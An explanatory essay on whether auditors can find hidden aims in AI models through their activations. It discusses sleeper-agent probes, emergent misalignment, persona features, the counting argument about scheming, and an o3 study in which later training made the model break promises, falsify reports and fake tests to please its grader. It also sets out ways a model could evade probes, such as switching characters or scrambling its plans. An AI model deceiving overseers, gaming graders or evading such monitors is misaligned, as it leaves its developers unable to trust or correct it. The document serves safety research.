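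This may reveal little about a model with a secret aim. Training taught the model to write safe code in response to one cue and flawed code in response to another. Any network that learns to do this has to distinguish the two cases somewhere, whether it has a secret aim or just a learned reflex. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the signal was so prominent because of how they had inserted the behaviour, and said that their results provided little information about deception that arises naturally.

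A result from Wen and colleagues adds to the doubt. They tried a similar probe on models that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people, and it scored near chance, even though they replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings for the best score. But the two tests differ somewhat, since Anthropic's probe predicted the response to a cue from the prompt, while Wen and colleagues' probe had to tell correct programs from incorrect ones after the model had written them.

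### Information that is there and information that someone can find

Anthropic's researchers also tried 1,000 random directions as probes. Most did badly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953, so even an arbitrary direction can contain most of the information a developer wants. The researchers could identify that direction only because they already knew which prompts would lead to flawed code. A developer without that knowledge could not tell which of the 1,000 directions to use, or whether a high score on any of them meant danger or safety.

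The premise that an overseer can decode whatever is in the activations therefore combines two claims. It is one thing for some calculation to recover the hidden fact, and another for someone to find that calculation without knowing what the fact is. A well-encrypted file contains its text for anyone who has the key, and is useless to everyone else. A model that scrambled its plans in this way would have to unscramble them to use them, and the overseer has a copy of the steps that do so. But they would have to recognise those steps among billions of other operations, and the result might be a changed action rather than a readable plan. (Researchers who found the secrets of models trained to keep them knew what kind of secret to look for.)

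Some parts of a computation may also be hard to interpret in isolation. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a counter in a program that repeats some step. The counter has a clear role, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who tried to label it by collecting the inputs that produce high values might never work out its purpose.

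According to the essay, how much this matters depends on whether researchers want examples or guarantees. Researchers looking for examples of worrying behaviour can do well with the features that current tools find, even if much of the model's computation works in other ways. But listing every feature, checking that none is dangerous and declaring the model safe requires assuming that the list includes everything important. That assumption is very hard to support because it is generally difficult to prove that something is absent.

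*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* suggests looking for the abilities that strategic deception requires rather than deception itself. A strategic deceiver probably needs models of the world, itself and the user's beliefs, along with a lasting goal and often some way to reason unobserved. AI models use most of these abilities in ordinary work, so researchers can collect plenty of examples without waiting for a model to scheme.

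But a good tutor also keeps track of what a pupil believes, so finding one of these abilities in a model is weak evidence that it is deceptive. It would be more informative to find that a model didn't represent the developer's beliefs at all while it wrote a misleading message, since this would suggest that the message came from habit or a mistake. Even then, the model might have tracked those beliefs in a form the tool can't read.

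Training a model against any detector makes that detector's readings weaker evidence, because the training may remove the signal it relies on without removing the model's deceptive aim.

### The version that survives

The argument is defensible if it is limited to facts that a model acts on. If a model reliably adapts its behaviour to some fact across many new situations, its activations must carry information about that fact when it chooses what to do. An overseer who has the weights and everything the model could read can in principle recover that information. The model's aim may not be represented separately, and the overseer then has to infer the aim from which facts the model responds to and how it uses them.

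This suggests looking at a model's choices as well as its statements, and at facts about oversight as well as signs of deception. The developer of the delivery-date model could run many pairs of repairs that differ only in whether someone will open the test file. If the model fakes fewer tests when it expects an inspection, the expectation must be in its activations when it decides. The developer could train a probe on those pairs and use it to detect when the model expects an inspection in other sessions. A probe for "this is deceptive" might miss the behaviour completely if the model had learned to treat inspections as one more obstacle to finishing its work.

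The developer can run the experiment because they thought of inspections and could describe them. A model might base the same decision on something the developer never thought to vary, or on a distinction people have no word for.

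## Would a hidden agent think in terms that people can recognise?

A model that acts on a hidden fact must carry some trace of it, but the trace is useless to a developer who can't interpret it. If none of the model's concepts matched human ones, the ontology mismatch that makes reporters so hard to train would also prevent an auditor from understanding the trace. The persona selection model is a theory that gives reasons to expect the model's concepts to be more familiar than that.

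*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the first stage of training teaches a language model to simulate many people and fictional characters, including fictional AIs, because it has to predict stories about them. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. According to the theory, later training selects and refines one of the simulated characters, the assistant, whose traits explain much of what the finished system does.

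### Training as evidence about a character

In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each later training example acts as evidence about who the assistant is. If the assistant gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, training raises the weight of characters who would do that and lowers the weight of the rest. As Bayes' rule, this is

$\Pr(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto \Pr(y \mid x, \text{character}) \Pr(\text{character})$.

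Suppose the assistant initially gives 90% weight to a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Their chances of writing a security flaw into a given piece of code are 0.1%, 5% and 50% respectively. After one example of flawed code, the malicious programmer's weight is 48%, and after two it is 92%.

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model bad in general. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. The effect disappears if the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, since a helpful programmer would write it when asked. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states.

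One critic objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so if the trained models had stayed harmless, that would have seemed to confirm the theory too. The example above partly answers this, because after thousands of pieces of code the starting weights hardly matter. But the outcome then depends on how often each kind of programmer writes such code, and nobody measured that beforehand. The bird names are better evidence, since it is hard to see how the theory could have predicted anything else.

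### Why audits might stay tractable

Marks and colleagues give three reasons why researchers should still be able to audit a model's internals if the theory is right. First, dangerous behaviour would come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors could list what to look for. Second, the model would represent its own deception much as it represents deception by people in its training text, and that text contains plenty of examples for training probes. Third, the character's traits might be active while the model runs.

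The developer of the delivery-date model could use all three. They could collect stories about builders who fake safety inspections and stories about honest builders, train a probe to separate the two, and check whether the probe responds when the model replaces the test. This might even work for an aim the model has in every session, because the developer could compare the assistant with characters who don't share that aim.

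### The toxic persona feature

Some of the best evidence that such traits are readable comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained versions of GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked it for quick ways to make money.

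To find out what the bad training had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, built from the kind of text used in the first stage of GPT-4o's training. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. They then added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave.

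Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the badly trained versions. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes signalled misalignment before tests of the model's answers did.

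Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models broadly malicious, and some of them mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought. A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the training drew on a representation the models already had.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

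However, none of these models was hiding anything. The researchers found the features with prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, and a hidden agent would behave well on those prompts. Its traits might still be active, but these experiments don't test that. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to exploit the scoring of real coding tasks, which is closer to faking a test. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious.

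### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Marks and colleagues describe similar directions that Chen and colleagues found for other traits, such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. These directions in activation space are called persona vectors. Adding one to a model's activations brings out the trait. The vectors also track changes in the model's character, whether those changes come from a prompt or from further training. The vector for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that related directions appear early in the first stage of training and still work after the later stages.

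Lu and colleagues mapped the characters a model can play and found an "Assistant axis", with the assistant at one extreme, near helpful, professional people. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes this axis as the direction along which a trained model's characters vary most. If researchers push a model's activations away from the assistant end, it seems to stop identifying as an AI assistant, and emotional conversations can cause a similar drift. The axis already exists before assistant training, when it seems to represent human characters who resemble the assistant.

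*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also found that probes for emotion work equally well before and after that training. These findings support the claim that models reuse what they learned in the first stage. In one study, under 1% of the features were specific to later training. Such features often concern behaviour like refusing requests or responding to false information.

Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in this evidence. The representations that a model reuses may be easier to interpret than those it builds from scratch later, in which case current tools would find mostly reused ones even if the new ones were just as important. They compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. The risk seems especially high for an autoencoder built only from first-stage text, because it has had no chance to learn features that appear later.

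### Agency outside the assistant

Even if researchers could read the assistant's character perfectly, something else in the network might be pursuing goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, with the assistant as a person inside it. On that view, the system has no goals of its own that the assistant serves.

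Other views lie between these. The assistant might be a role played by another humanlike character, who could distort the role to serve its own interests. Or the network might be generating a story in which a sincerely helpful assistant later becomes corrupt. An auditor who studied only the assistant would find no plan to betray anyone, because the assistant has none.

A network could also learn a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so a lie detector that reads the character's beliefs would find no lie. A truth probe whose readings follow the persona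 could be misled in the same way. FAR.AI's probe almost never flagged the Bird Labs organism's false denials to free customers, and that organism may have worked a little like this.

The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Without the usual chat formatting, trained models mostly behave like plain text predictors. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats in this form, it continued with the computer code that might surround those words in a file. This is some evidence against an alien agent with its own goals, but an agent that was hiding would also have reason to produce ordinary text.

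In another experiment, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would flip a coin, then ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it landed heads or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the same model before its assistant training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

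The assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence for one explanation over another.

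Their main argument for locating agency in the characters is that reusing an ability is easier than building a new one. After the first stage of training, a model can simulate agents with all sorts of goals, and later training mostly requires behaviour that a helpful person might show. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. But goal-directed behaviour can arise without any human character behind it, since networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman levels at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone.

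More reinforcement learning gives it more opportunity to do so. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their theory getting worse at predicting models' behaviour during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful. In its summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the theory describes an important part of current behaviour, but less confident that the theory is complete or will stay accurate.

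Heavy training might also distort the assistant without replacing it, much as a whale's flipper has the same bones as a hand but doesn't look like one. An auditor could find the part of the network that once represented an honest assistant and not realise that its meaning of "honest" had gradually widened to allow any lie that helps finish a task.

### The counting argument and its parody

Other researchers doubt that a hidden agent is likely to arise. Much of the case for expecting one rests on a counting argument that Carlsmith set out in *Scheming AIs*. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while a model that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. More of the possible models that score well are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which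 scheming is a serious possibility because there are many ways to become a schemer, unless there is some reason to think training avoids them.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks only ever memorise their training data. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

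$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$.

Almost all the assignments that fit the 992 examples are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet networks trained on such problems learn to add new numbers. They do so even though training can also reach bad solutions. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks are often close to those of good ones.

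Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to assume that every possibility is equally likely. The result then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour, and think that talk of goals just summarises patterns in what it does. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

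Carlsmith answered with an example. Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, it is reasonable to give a lot of weight to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing the week before, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly favoured the cinema, but this is little evidence about where he eats. Likewise, the fact that networks don't just memorise shows that training favours some solutions over others, but not that it disfavours schemers.

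### What a schemer saves and what it costs

Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents, argued that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things and should have counted programs written as endless strings of random bits. A simple rule for addition fixes only a few bits and leaves the others free, so many more strings contain the rule than contain a long table of memorised answers. Counting this way gives the correct prediction that networks will generalise.

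It may also predict scheming. Suppose it takes $a$ bits to specify the simplest goal that developers would want, and $l$ bits to specify only that the model has some long-term goal. Random bits specify the first with probability $2^{-a}$ and the second with probability $2^{-l}$. If $l$ is smaller than $a$, schemers are $2^{a-l}$ times as common as models with the goal developers would want.

This calculation assumes that both kinds of model need the same machinery for understanding the world and making plans. But a schemer also has to work out that good performance will serve its goal, and each extra computation requires the weights to take particular values. For comparison, an image generator could draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are countless llamas it could draw, but there are far more networks whose early layers do nothing in particular.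 If a schemer's extra reasoning fixes another $r$ bits, schemers are more common only if

$l + r < a$.

Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs any advantage of having a loosely specified goal. Any capable model already represents ideas such as honesty and reward, so using one of them as a goal should add very little complexity. Carlsmith thinks this may be part of the strongest argument against scheming. But the argument also depends on training ending up with the kind of model it favours overall, and training might instead settle on the first adequate one it reaches.

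One of the essay's authors replied to Hubinger that reasoning about random programs may not apply to neural networks. Nobody has measured $a$, $l$ or $r$ for a real network, so the formula mainly shows what the two sides disagree about. Carlsmith's 25% and the essay's 0.1% are both personal judgements.

### What reinforcement learning did to o3

Experiments can test more directly whether training adds aims that developers did not intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained its capabilities, without safety training.

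While the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers. The team therefore changed what the models believed, by training them on synthetic documents like those Slocum and colleagues had used to implant false facts. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style, $f$, and that users prefer the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, then

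$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{users prefer } f)$.

A large positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The documents have to describe these preferences as conflicting, because a model that learned only about the grader's might treat users' preferences as the same.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little from earlier to later versions.

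The team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the work. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
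|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often stated its reason in its chain of thought. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar pattern in a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three model organisms, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each had learned to please. However, the researchers could not rule out that some other difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. The main results also come from a single training run without safety training, so the percentages may not apply to released models.

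The study still weakens Belrose and Pope's reassuring argument about how networks generalise. Doing what the grader rewards is also a general pattern, and it fits the training at least as well as doing what developers intend. But following the grader is not necessarily scheming, since a model might have no goal beyond a high score on the current task. The method can't distinguish that model from one that seeks approval to protect a longer-term goal.

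The aim also seems at least partly readable. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading its activations detected unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes found that the model represented tasks with easily exploited scoring differently from other tasks, and the difference grew during training. Steering the activations against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation. So an aim that develops through reinforcement learning can still involve a concept that people have a word for.

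### What an auditor would find

Each view suggests a different result if the developer of the delivery-date model examines its activations while it fakes tests.

| View | Likely source of the faked tests | What the auditor would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The assistant's character | Familiar traits, such as dishonesty, that also appear in stories about people |
| Actor | Another character playing the assistant | Familiar traits, but in a character that a probe for the assistant's beliefs might miss |
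| Switching rule | A change of character | Sincere characters, and a switch shortly before the test is faked |
| Masked shoggoth | The network's own goals | A sincere-looking assistant whose traits don't explain the faking |
| No separate goals (Belrose and Pope) | Habits from training | Patterns tied to particular situations, with no hidden goal behind them |
| Reward-seeking | Beliefs about the grader | A representation of the grader that affects whether the model fakes tests |

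The developer could apply the probe trained on stories about builders to versions of the model saved throughout reinforcement learning. If the probe responded to most of the faked tests in early versions but few in later ones, the later training might have built something that the persona selection model doesn't cover. Alternatively, the faking might have become a habit that no longer involves any thought of dishonesty.

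The developer could distinguish these by using synthetic documents to change what the model believes about how its repairs are graded. A habit should mostly persist after the change. If the model instead changes how it fakes tests to suit the new grading, it is probably pursuing an aim, even if nobody can yet find that aim in its activations.
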